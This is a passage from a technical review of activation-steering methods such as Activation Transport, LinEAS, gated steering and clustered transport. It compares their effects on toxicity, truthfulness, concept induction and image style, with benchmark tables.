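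In the published definition, both the source and the target activations pass through the earlier maps. From the second edited layer on, the target activations therefore come from running target texts through a partly edited model. This helps the later maps handle the shifts that occur during generation, but it weakens the claim that AcT returns activations to the distribution the model learned in training.

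Refitting helped only slightly. On Gemma2-2B, it lowered toxicity from 0.62% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT and from 0.65% to 0.56% with Linear-AcT, while Wikipedia perplexity rose by 0.1 and 0.25 points, respectively. Both reductions in toxicity are smaller than the variation between runs. On Llama3-8B, toxicity as measured by the classifier barely changed. *LinEAS*, a later method, instead trains the maps of all layers together.

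The maps add little memory or computation. The slopes and intercepts for all 52 edited normalization layers in Gemma2-2B take up less than a megabyte. If the strength is fixed and a linear layer comes just before the edit, merging the map into that layer's weights avoids any extra time during generation. Merging isn't possible with a transport support, because checking whether a value is in range is not a linear operation.

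### What a strength of 1 means

The parameter λ sets AcT's strength by interpolating between no edit at 0 and the full map at 1. At λ = 1, each coordinate has the target's mean and approximately its spread. At lower values, both change in proportion to λ. For example, if a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source, and mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 in the target, then λ = 0.5 gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75.

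Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with the strength α of older methods, which has no upper limit and whose best value changes with the model, layer and task, but a mean shift can use the same scale. With a slope of 1, the interpolated edit is hⱼ + λ(m₁ − m₀), which is CAA with α = λ. A strength of 1 closes the whole gap between the means in both methods, but Linear-AcT also corrects the spread. The contrast is fairer for ITI-C, whose classifier vector has no natural length corresponding to the gap.

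The reason to stop at λ = 1 is stronger for Linear-AcT than for a mean shift. Interpolating multiplies hⱼ by 1 + λ(wⱼ − 1). If the slope wⱼ is 0.5, this factor is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 2, where every activation gets the same value on that coordinate. Above λ = 2, the factor is negative and reverses the order of the activations. A mean shift can overshoot the target, but it preserves the differences between activations.

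### Earlier methods as special cases

Many older edits also have the form wⱼhⱼ + bⱼ and differ only in how they set the two numbers:

| Method | Slope | Intercept at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | Target mean |
| AURA | Smaller for coordinates that better separate the two sets | 0 |
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| ITI-C | 1 | Taken from a linear classifier |
| CAA, ITI-M and Mean-AcT | 1 | m₁ − m₀ |
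| Linear-AcT | Least-squares fit | m₁ − wm₀ |

Det-zero and AURA edit only the coordinates that distinguish the two sets well. Det-zero sets each of these coordinates to its target mean, and AURA weakens them. ITI-M is a version of ITI that uses the difference of means.

These methods share this form, but not all of them transport activations between the two sets. Only shifting by the difference of means is guaranteed to move the source mean to the target mean. Weakening a coordinate, or using a shift taken from a classifier or a single pair of prompts, may not.

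### Correlations stay as they were

A per-coordinate map can miss differences in the correlation between coordinates. Suppose the source and target are both two-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate, but the coordinates are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both, so Linear-AcT uses slope 1 and intercept 0 for each and leaves every activation unchanged. Exact quantile maps would do the same.

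The full Gaussian map is the square root of the target covariance:

W = [0.894 0.447; 0.447 0.894],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. It sends (1, 1) to about (1.34, 1.34) and (1, −1) to about (0.45, −0.45), which stretches the round cloud along one diagonal and squeezes it along the other. Without this map, the point (1, −1) stays where it is, 3.2 standard deviations from the target mean in its direction, although it was only 1.4 from the source mean.

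More generally, rescaling coordinates by positive slopes changes their covariances but leaves their correlations unchanged. The moved activations therefore combine the target's widths with the source's correlations. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), which steers image generators, similarly criticizes Linear-AcT because it can rescale the cloud of activations but not rotate it.

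The result also depends on the choice of axes. If we measured the same activations along the two diagonals, the target's coordinates would be uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1.34 and 0.45. Separate maps for the two diagonals would then reproduce the full Gaussian map. AcT fits its maps along the language model's own coordinates, and the theory doesn't guarantee that these are good axes for a given behaviour.

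### Rescaling does not help with toxicity

On Gemma2-2B, the two versions removed nearly the same amount of toxicity, so the toxicity test comes close to comparing them at equal effect. The table shows their results at λ = 1 for edits at three kinds of location: after the normalization steps that follow each block, after attention, and in the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

| Model and location | Edit | Toxic completions | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of generated text | MMLU |
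|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| Normalization | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
| Attention | Mean-AcT | 1.06% | 14.08 | 7.23 | 52.5% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.90% | 14.21 | 7.24 | 52.2% |
| MLP | Mean-AcT | 1.30% | 14.33 | 7.02 | 52.4% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.30% | 14.89 | 7.53 | 51.9% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
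| Attention | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

At the normalization layers of Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT, which rescales as well as shifts, raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81 points, compared with 0.23 for Mean-AcT, which only shifts, and did not remove more toxicity. The pattern was the same at the MLP layers. At the attention layers, Linear-AcT removed slightly more toxicity but raised perplexity slightly more, and the difference in toxicity was within the variation between runs. On Llama3-8B, the two methods had similar toxicity rates when scored by the classifier, but Mean-AcT had a lower rate when scored by the model judge (5.6% compared with 6.7%).

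A likely reason for the extra damage is that toxic texts tend to vary less than non-toxic ones, which gives slopes above 1. Linear-AcT then also stretches the differences between tokens in ordinary prose, while a mean shift preserves them.

Rescaling preserved the variety of the output slightly better than the other edits did. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the completions in a set resemble one another, was 0.130 for unedited Gemma2-2B, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI-C. This is a small point in favour of faithfulness, since an edit that preserves the spread of activations might also preserve the range of texts. Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether each completion still fits its prompt.

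Rodríguez and colleagues also plotted the distributions of selected coordinates before and after editing. After editing with Linear-AcT, the values overlapped well with the target distribution, while ITI-C often shifted them too little or too far. The plots do not include Mean-AcT, so they show Linear-AcT's advantage over a classifier vector but not whether it also improves on the difference of means.

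### A small gain in truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the highest probability to the correct answer, and MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to true answers. The edits below apply to all normalization layers at λ = 1.

| Model | Edit | MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
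| Gemma2-2B | None | 21.05% | 32.80% | 53.10% |
| | Mean-AcT | 25.07% | 38.68% | 51.81% |
| | Linear-AcT | 26.00% | 40.17% | 51.47% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 25.46% | 40.27% | 65.35% |
| | Mean-AcT | 32.88% | 48.23% | 64.83% |
| | Linear-AcT | 33.22% | 48.69% | 64.78% |

Linear-AcT was more truthful on both models but also lost slightly more MMLU accuracy. On Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT gained 3.1 points of MC1 for every point of MMLU it lost, and Linear-AcT gained 3.0. The corresponding figures on Llama3-8B are about 14.3 and 13.6. Slightly stronger steering would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that rescaling makes a better edit. (On Apple's website, Rodríguez and colleagues give the gains as "4.9x" and "7.5x", but they are percentage points.)

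The comparison with ITI-C is stricter because ITI-C's strength had to keep MMLU accuracy no more than 0.1 points below that of the best AcT edit. Under this limit, ITI-C reached an MC1 of 24.53% on Gemma2-2B and 30.11% on Llama3-8B. Mean-AcT beat it on both models. The shift alone accounts for most of Linear-AcT's lead over ITI-C on Llama3-8B, but only a little over a third on Gemma2-2B, where rescaling adds the rest.

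These results also depend on which layers are edited. When Linear-AcT edited only the attention layers of Gemma2-2B, MC1 rose to 21.71%, compared with 23.18% for ITI-C. Editing Llama3-8B's MLP layers with Linear-AcT lowered MC2 to 39.34%, below the unedited model's score, and MMLU to 60.98%. Setting λ to 1 can remove the need to search for a strength, but users still have to find the right layers.

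### Inducing concepts: a better-calibrated dial

The two versions differ most clearly when they are used to add a concept. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps for seven concepts, such as football, clouds and churches, and generated 500 sentences at each strength with Gemma2-2B. They then used Llama3-8B-instruct to classify whether each sentence referred to the concept.

Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where a median of 87% of sentences referred to the concept and perplexity was 8.5. Above 1, the concept appeared less often and perplexity rose quickly. Mean-AcT peaked at a higher strength, about 2.5, which the study attributes to its poorer approximation of the transport map.

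At λ = 1, both versions move the average source activation by the same amount, at least in the first edited layer, so the extra effect of Linear-AcT must come from its slopes. If sentences about football vary less than sentences in general, most slopes are below 1, and the map shrinks the variation that would otherwise lead the text back to other topics. A mean shift leaves that variation in place and may need to be larger to overcome it. The shrinking factor also explains why Linear-AcT breaks down soon after λ passes 1.

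A peak near 1 is useful because a researcher can start there without searching for the right strength. But it does not show that Linear-AcT produces better text for the same amount of the concept. On this task, ITI-C, which adds a fixed vector instead of rescaling, reached about the same concept presence and perplexity once its strength was tuned to 5.

The other tasks didn't require rescaling for a consistent setting either. In the toxicity and truthfulness tests, Mean-AcT's best strength was also 1 nearly everywhere, while ITI-C's best strength for toxicity ranged from 1 to 13. Most of the improvement comes from expressing the vector in units of the gap between the means.

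### Full transport on other models

Setting λ = 1 does not have the same effect on behaviour in every model. Dixon and colleagues reran AcT at λ = 1 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, editing all layers. The share of outputs that referred to the chosen concept rose from 2% to 71% on Gemma, but only from 4% to 25% on Llama.

The damage was severe on both models. On Gemma, Wikipedia perplexity rose from 32.3 to 91.2 and MMLU accuracy fell from 54.9% to 46.6%. On Llama, perplexity rose from 24.2 to 38.6 and accuracy fell from 55.7% to 43.1%. AcT worked best on Gemma when applied at the normalization steps after each block. Llama lacks these steps, which may explain part of the difference in effect. Leaving out the first and last layers generally reduced both the effect and the damage.

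AcT had milder side effects when it was used to reduce toxicity. On Gemma, the toxicity rate measured by a model judge fell from 34.4% to 8.3%, while Wikipedia perplexity barely changed and MMLU fell by 2.6 points. On Llama, the rate measured by the same judge fell only from 26.8% to 25.7%, although the rate measured by a toxicity classifier fell from 21.9% to 10.0%.

Dixon and colleagues also gave more weight in the target to the examples that contribute most to a concept, as estimated from the model's gradients and curvature. Full transport to this weighted target induced concepts in 72% of Gemma's outputs, about as often as before, but MMLU accuracy fell to 26.7%, barely above guessing, and Wikipedia perplexity exceeded 1,000. Fully moving each coordinate separately to match a set of real target examples can therefore still severely damage the model.

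*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies locations in a model where steering towards a concept has the opposite of the intended effect. At these locations, λ = 1 still describes where the activations end up, but the behaviour changes in the wrong direction. Replacing AcT's map with the reverse map there gave better results than ordinary AcT in every case tested.

### Text that never needed steering

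AcT fits its maps to source activations but applies them to everything the model processes or generates. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) points out that most steering methods treat every input as if it came from the source set.

In the example with source mean 0 and target mean 3, an activation already at 3 needs no edit. If it is within the observed range, Linear-AcT still moves it to 4.5, three standard deviations above the target mean. A mean shift doesn't rescale, so it moves the activation further, to 6, which is six standard deviations above the target mean.

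Their remedy is a gate for each token:

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h),

where T is any steering map and g(h) is the estimated probability that the token belongs to the source set. They train this estimate on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The gate improved the trade-off between toxicity and lost ability across whole sweeps of strength on three models.

Adding the gate to a CAA vector lowered toxicity on Qwen2.5-7B from 14.2% to 9.8%, with both the gated and ungated versions required to keep perplexity within 5% of the original and MMLU within 3%. Under the same limits, the gated CAA vector also left less toxicity on all three models than the ungated per-coordinate maps of *LinEAS* (2025), so choosing when to edit helped more here than fitting a slope to every coordinate.

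### Controlling style in images

AcT also works on image generators, where activations belong to positions in the image instead of tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues averaged the activations over positions to fit the maps, then applied the maps at every position. For style control, the source set was 2,048 image captions, and the target set was the same captions with words added for a style such as anime or watercolour.

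On the image model SDXL, full transport raised the share of images that an automatic classifier judged to have the wanted style from about 12% to 95%. The images kept about 80% of their original similarity to the caption. AcT worked best at λ = 1 on both SDXL and FLUX, a second image model, while ITI-C worked best at a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.

The sample images weakly suggest that rescaling matters more for style than for toxicity. Linear-AcT produced all six styles in a picture of a plane, while Mean-AcT failed to produce art nouveau for the plane and both art nouveau and impressionism for a fire engine. These are individual images, however, and Linear-AcT also had little visible effect when used to turn a FLUX picture of a cat into a sketch or a watercolour.

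Image models often draw an object that the prompt tells them to leave out, such as a pink elephant. A further test tried to remove such objects. The source set contained captions with the elephant, and the target set contained the same captions without it. Both AcT versions removed the unwanted objects and preserved more of the scene than ITI-C, which needed a stronger edit and could lose the rest of the image.

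### Masked diffusion language models

*An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* (Lek et al., 2026) extends transport-based steering to masked diffusion models. Most language models write from left to right, but these models start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, using context from both sides.

Like AcT, their method pools the activations of source and target prompts and fits an affine map between them, matching the means and the second moments, which describe spread. Adding a vector is again a special case, as is directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a chosen direction. On three models (LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct), the map raised instruction-following accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points without slowing generation.

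These models also offer a form of control that left-to-right models lack, because the sampler has to choose which hidden positions to reveal next. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) explains that an activation edit changes what the model predicts at each step, but a map between activation distributions does not directly set the sampler's choice, which strongly affects the quality of the text.

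## LinEAS: training the maps of all layers together

Activation Transport fits its maps one layer at a time, in order, so each map accounts for the edits at earlier layers. But it fits each map only to match the activations at that map's own layer, without considering the effect on later layers. *LinEAS*, from the same group at Apple, fits the maps of all layers at once. In the first version of the paper, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) attribute poor steering on new text to layer-by-layer fitting.

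A good match at one layer can cause a bad one at the next. Suppose each layer has one coordinate. At the first layer, the source values are −1, 0 and 1 and the target values are −3, 1 and 2. The next layer sets negative values to zero and multiplies the rest by 10, so it turns the target values into 0, 10 and 20. The best-fitting line for the first layer alone multiplies the source values by 2.5, giving −2.5, 0 and 2.5, with a total squared error of 1.5. The next layer turns these into 0, 0 and 25. Two of the values are now equal, and no later map can separate them. The best-fitting line at the second layer gives 5, 5 and 20, with a total squared error of 50.

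Adding 1 at the first layer instead gives 0, 1 and 2. This is a worse match at that layer, with an error of 9, but the next layer then produces exactly 0, 10 and 20 with no further edit. Only a method that counts the errors at both layers would select this edit.

### One loss for every layer

LinEAS uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, with a slope and an intercept for each coordinate. It chooses them to minimize

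C = Σ over layers ℓ and coordinates j of W₂²(edited source, unedited target).

For each coordinate, W₂² is the average squared difference between the two sorted lists of values. The source values at a layer include the effects of the edits at that layer and all earlier ones, while the target values come from the unedited model. In Activation Transport, the target texts also pass through the earlier maps, so LinEAS's targets are arguably closer to activations the model produces naturally.

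The loss doesn't directly penalize wrong correlations between coordinates in the same layer. But the next layer mixes those coordinates, so a wrong correlation can appear there as a wrong spread in a single coordinate, which the loss does penalize. The loss also doesn't put layers on a common scale, so layers with larger activations can dominate the total.

Before training, the program runs the target texts through the model once and stores their activations. At each step, it runs source texts through the model with the current maps in place and adds up the loss. It then uses backpropagation to compute how a small change to each slope and intercept would change the total, and adjusts them to reduce it. The model's own weights stay fixed. Because the loss compares sorted lists, the source and target texts don't need to be paired.

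An optional penalty favours maps that edit few coordinates. It has two parts:

R₁ = Σ over ℓ of (‖w_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁),

R_G = Σ over ℓ of √d_ℓ (‖w_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖b_ℓ‖₂),

where w_ℓ and b_ℓ hold the slopes and intercepts of layer ℓ, and d_ℓ is its number of coordinates. The first part adds up absolute values and selects individual coordinates. The second uses the ordinary length of each layer's vectors, which allows it to switch off a whole layer.

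After each training step, the program moves every slope towards 1 and every intercept towards 0 by a small fixed amount, without overshooting. If the amount is 0.01, a slope of 1.2 becomes 1.19, and a slope of 1.005 becomes 1. The group penalty then shrinks each layer's vector of changes as a whole, setting it to zero if its length is below a threshold. The map leaves a coordinate unchanged if its slope is 1 and its intercept is 0.

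### Toxicity with 32 examples of each kind

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted each method to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments. They tested it on four models, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), whose 2,546 prompts draw toxic answers more often. The same classifier scored the answers to both. The table shows the results for Gemma2-2B, without the sparsity penalty. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is a deliberately strong comparison because its reward came from the same classifier.

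| Edit on Gemma2-2B | Toxic completions | Toxic on TET | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00% | 13.4% | 14.8 | 53.0% |
| CAA, every layer | 0.80% | 2.4% | 23.5 | 26.9% |
| CAA, middle layer | 4.93% | 14.0% | 14.9 | 51.5% |
| ITI-C | 1.17% | 7.2% | 14.0 | 52.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.8% | 14.8 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.0% | 15.5 | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.83% | 3.5% | 15.4 | 52.6% |

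CAA at every layer and LinEAS removed similar amounts of toxicity from the first set of prompts, but CAA lowered MMLU accuracy almost to the level of guessing. The way the CAA baseline was set up could also explain this drop, so we can't conclude from this result that a fixed vector destroys the model's abilities or that matching distributions protects them.

CAA added its full vector at each of the 26 layers, without tuning the strength or refitting the vectors. It added them to the residual stream, a running total that each block of the model reads and adds to, so a shift at one layer carries forward to the next. If the gap between the source and target means were the same at every layer and the blocks passed each shift on unchanged, the first addition would close the gap, and after all 26 the activations would have moved 26 times as far as needed. Real blocks alter what they receive, but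 adding the full gap again after earlier edits have partly closed it still tends to overshoot.

Refitting avoids this. Mean-AcT also shifts activations at many layers without rescaling them, and it kept most of the model's MMLU accuracy in the earlier toxicity test.

Much of the harm also came from using too few examples. When Rodríguez and colleagues used 1,024 texts of each kind, CAA at every layer gave an MMLU accuracy of 46.4% and a perplexity of 16.4, with toxicity at 0.70%. Increasing the number of texts, with no other change, recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. But on DeepSeek-7B the extra texts did not help, and perplexity stayed above 1,000.

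ITI-C is a fairer fixed-vector baseline because it used a tuned strength of 0.5. It kept nearly all of Gemma's MMLU accuracy and even lowered perplexity. LinEAS was less toxic, especially on TET, but its side effects were slightly larger, so the table does not compare the two at equal effect. With 1,024 texts, ITI-C beat LinEAS on all four measures, and Linear-AcT on all but MMLU:

| Edit on Gemma2-2B, 1,024 texts | Toxic completions | Toxic on TET | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
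|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 0.30% | 2.7% | 14.7 | 52.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.07% | 6.1% | 14.9 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.95% | 3.5% | 15.8 | 51.3% |

The results on the other three models favour the distribution methods. For example, on Qwen-7B with 32 texts, ITI-C gave 20.7% toxicity on TET and 74.2% on MMLU, while LinEAS gave 15.4% and 73.6%. ITI-C's side effects on these models were so small that a higher strength might have been acceptable, but the experiment used the same strength for all of them.

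Matching distributions does not by itself prevent a collapse in MMLU accuracy either. Rodríguez and colleagues also used 32 examples of each kind to make models more truthful. In that test, Linear-AcT lowered Gemma2-2B's MMLU accuracy to 27.6%, about as far as CAA had in the toxicity test, while LinEAS kept it at 52.1%. Linear-AcT and LinEAS use the same kind of map, so the difference must come from how and where they fit it.

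### What joint training adds

In the first table, each method edits the type of layer that worked best for it overall. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested Linear-AcT and LinEAS at the same normalization layers, and this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of joint training. The results below use 32 texts of each kind.

| Model | Edit | Toxic completions | Toxic on TET | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
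| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.00% | 13.4% | 53.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 7.3% | 51.5% |
| | LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 4.30% | 18.6% | 48.3% |
| | Linear-AcT | 5.62% | 24.3% | 46.0% |
| | LinEAS | 2.30% | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | None | 3.00% | 23.1% | 61.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 2.75% | 25.5% | 57.7% |
| | LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-7B | None | 3.92% | 25.2% | 74.3% |
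| | Linear-AcT | 2.77% | 20.6% | 72.2% |
| | LinEAS | 1.88% | 15.4% | 73.6% |

LinEAS removed more toxicity and preserved more MMLU accuracy than Linear-AcT on all four models. A difference in steering strength can't easily explain both results, because stronger steering normally lowers accuracy more. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT made the output more toxic than it was without steering.

The advantage largely disappeared when both methods edited the output of the attention layers instead. LinEAS had lower toxicity on TET than Linear-AcT for three models, but its MMLU accuracy on those models was also lower, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. On Gemma, it removed less toxicity than Linear-AcT. Joint training therefore makes the choice of layers less critical, but it doesn't produce a better edit at every location.

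More data also narrows the gap. With 1,024 texts, Linear-AcT had slightly lower TET toxicity than LinEAS on the DeepSeek and Qwen models at each method's preferred layers. In the truthfulness test on Qwen-7B, Linear-AcT raised MC1 from 37.8% to 42.6%, while LinEAS raised it to 39.6%, with almost the same MMLU accuracy. Joint training seems to matter most when the layer-by-layer fit is unreliable.

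Dixon and colleagues, working independently at Oxford with 2,000 texts of each kind, also found that how LinEAS compared with Activation Transport depended on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, full-strength LinEAS left 9.5% of outputs toxic, close to Activation Transport's 8.3%. On Llama-3.2-3B, it left 10.1% toxic, compared with 25.7% for Activation Transport, and MMLU accuracy was also higher with LinEAS, at 55.4% compared with 51.7%.

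LinEAS takes longer to fit than Linear-AcT. With 32 texts, fitting took 4 seconds for ITI-C, 16 for Linear-AcT, 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for reinforcement learning. Linear-AcT has a direct formula for its slopes and intercepts, while LinEAS needed 1,000 training steps through the whole model. The extra time is needed only once, since both methods apply the same kind of map during generation.

### Editing one coordinate in a hundred

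On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues gradually increased the sparsity penalty to edit fewer coordinates. After 1,000 training steps, they could cut the share of edited coordinates to about 1% without losing the reduction in toxicity. Perplexity fell and MMLU accuracy rose as the edits became sparser. Editing every coordinate had lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 73.6%, so there was little to recover.

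Training for 100 steps steered the model weakly, and training for 10,000 steps gradually damaged it, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With 1,024 texts, maps that edited 1% to 5% of the coordinates again reduced toxicity about as much as maps that edited all of them.

This result weakens the case for matching the whole distribution. A map that changes only 1% of the coordinates in the edited layers doesn't directly correct most differences between toxic and harmless texts, although its effects spread to later layers. If it reduces toxicity equally well, most of those differences probably have little to do with whether the output is toxic. Many may reflect topic, style, or the small sample.

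The group penalty also showed which layers mattered. In Gemma2-2B, the strongest penalties repeatedly selected the same few layers across five everyday concepts. In a separate test of 83 concept pairs, concepts that people judged more similar had more similar maps, and sparsity strengthened this relationship.

### Two concepts in one sentence

Combining edits is a harder test of control. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a separate map for each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), using 50 sentences about the concept and 50 about general situations. They then applied two maps in succession at every edited layer of Gemma2-2B and had the model continue "Once upon a time" 200 times for each pair. A second language model checked which concepts appeared in the continuations.

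| | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, with one map | 0.82 | 0.73 | – |
| A given concept, with two requested | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Both concepts in one text | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Linear-AcT was better at inducing one concept but nearly always failed to induce two together. For elephant and fishing, only two of its 200 texts contained both concepts, and those two were barely coherent. LinEAS produced 25 texts with both, including a story in which a fisherman gives a thirsty elephant some water. But on average, LinEAS included both concepts in fewer than one text in five, only slightly more often than a plain request in the prompt did.

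Affine maps are awkward to combine because the second acts on activations that the first has already moved. Suppose one map is 3 + 0.5h and the other is 1 + 0.5h. Applying them in that order gives 2.5 + 0.25h, and the reverse order gives 3.5 + 0.25h. Either way, the spread falls to a quarter of its original value, although each map was meant to halve it. Adding two fixed vectors gives the same result in either order and doesn't change the spread.

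Sparse maps reduce this interference when they edit different coordinates. But LinEAS already had a joint presence of 0.16 without a sparsity penalty, so most of its lead over Linear-AcT came from joint training. The comparison did not include fixed vectors, so it does not show whether affine maps combine better than vectors.

### Judging images by eye

Rodríguez and colleagues also steered the style of images from DMD2, an image generator, using 32 captions with the wanted style and 32 without it. LinEAS scored 0.30 and Linear-AcT scored 0.29 on an automatic measure of how well the images matched the style, and both kept similar amounts of the original image.

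The difference was clearer when people judged the images. Ten participants compared images from ITI-C, Linear-AcT and LinEAS for 100 combinations of prompt and concept, and picked the one that best blended the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the unsteered image. They chose LinEAS 63% of the time, and the other two methods 24% and 12% of the time.

This is one of the few direct tests of faithfulness, although a single answer had to cover both style and content. The result supports joint training more than affine maps in general, since Linear-AcT also uses affine maps. The image edits can also take less compute than they did in the original experiments. According to the released code for *LinEAS*, 50 steps at a higher learning rate give good results for most conditions.

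### Giving some examples more weight

All the methods so far give every target text equal weight, so a sentence that mentions football in passing counts as much as a match report. Dixon and colleagues give more weight to the texts that best express the concept. They set the weights using influence functions, which estimate how training on an example a little more would change the model.

They start with prompts that have one completion expressing the concept and another that doesn't. For "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall", these might be "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". Let q be the average direction in which changing the model's weights would favour the first kind of completion over the second. The influence of a text z is

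score(z) = −qᵀ(G + εI)⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the text, G approximates the curvature of the loss on ordinary text, and ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Training on z moves the weights roughly along −∇L(z), and the score measures how far this movement favours the concept. The inverse of G reduces the contribution of changes that would disturb the model's other predictions.

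The method calculates a separate score at each layer and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights change the transport plan. For example, if the source values 1, 2 and 3 have equal weight and the target values 2, 4 and 9 have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the target value 2 receives all the mass from source value 1 and half the mass from source value 2. The target mean is 4.25 instead of the 5 it would be with equal weights, and the spread changes too.

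Weighting reduces the effective amount of data used to fit each map. In a check on 1,000 toxic comments, the weights at the middle layers were so concentrated that the fit effectively used only 10 to 100 comments. Weighting can therefore make the fit noisier, even as it makes the examples more relevant.

For toxicity, Dixon and colleagues weighted the toxic source texts rather than the harmless targets. Weighting improved LinEAS at little cost, but seriously damaged the models when combined with Activation Transport's layer-by-layer fit:

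| Model | Edit | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 34.4% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| | LinEAS | 9.5% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| | Weighted LinEAS | 1.8% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| | Weighted Activation Transport | 3.1% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 26.8% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| | LinEAS | 10.1% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| | Weighted LinEAS | 5.2% | 25.1 | 55.4% |
| | Weighted Activation Transport | 17.7% | 34.7 | 27.6% |

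On Llama, weighted LinEAS halved the remaining toxicity with no loss of MMLU accuracy. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia text but rose from 24.7 to 25.8 on the generated text. The gains were smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a separate benchmark, where the toxicity rate given by the model judge fell from 4.1% to 3.4% on Gemma and from 4.7% to 3.9% on Llama. With about 1,000 prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

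Inducing concepts reduced general performance more. On Gemma, weighting raised LinEAS's success from 54% to 58% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 49.9% to 48.9%. On Llama, success rose from 29% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 49.7% to 41.0% and perplexity on Wikipedia text more than tripled. Leaving the first and last layers unedited restored Llama's accuracy to 54.4% but cut success to 9%, so nearly all of the effect depended on editing those two layers. For toxicity, leaving them unedited made little difference to weighted LinEAS.

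Weighting also had mixed effects on truthfulness. With 1,024 examples, it raised Activation Transport's MC2 on Gemma from 40.0% to 48.2%, while MC1 hardly changed. For LinEAS, MC2 rose only from 35.3% to 35.6%, and MC1 fell from 21.4% to 20.3%. Dixon and colleagues do not report perplexity or MMLU for these edits and leave comparisons at matched perplexity or ability to future work.

The toxicity result is also a reason to doubt that the best edit reproduces the example distributions as they are, because weighting deliberately changes one of them. Much of the benefit could come from better examples, which a fixed vector could also use by taking a weighted difference of means. It is also unclear whether the weights need influence functions. A ranking of texts by how far their activations lie along the concept direction takes less compute, and it had a correlation of only 0.32 with the influence-function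 ranking. But Dixon and colleagues did not test whether steering with this simpler ranking works any worse.

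## Clustered transport, and a test of whether it differs from a fixed vector

Weighting the examples changes a map's target distribution, but every map so far treats the source set and the target set each as a single group. Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups, and the activations for each kind may lie in a different region. A fixed vector would still shift them all by the same amount in the same direction.

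Abdullaev and colleagues designed CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering) for concepts that occupy several regions of activation space. It clusters the activations of each set, pairs the clusters by optimal transport, and moves each activation along a mixture of the cluster displacements, with more weight on the nearest clusters. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested how much this differs from adding a fixed vector. With the settings in the released code, the two methods hardly differ, and a short proof shows why.

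### Where the covariances drop out

The theory behind CHaRS describes each set as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussian clouds with their own means and covariances. There is no general formula for the optimal map between two mixtures, but the problem becomes manageable if the transport plan must itself be a Gaussian mixture. It then splits into two levels. Between any source cloud i and target cloud j, the best map Tᵢⱼ is the affine Gaussian map used for covariance matching. A small table P records how much of each source cloud goes to each target cloud, chosen to minimize the sum of squared Wasserstein distances between clouds, weighted by the amount moved.

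An activation could have come from any of the source clouds, and each cloud may go to several targets. The theoretical map averages over both:

T(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pr(i | h) · (Pᵢⱼ/pᵢ) · Tᵢⱼ(h),

where pᵢ is the share of the source set in cloud i, and Pr(i | h) is the probability that h came from it.

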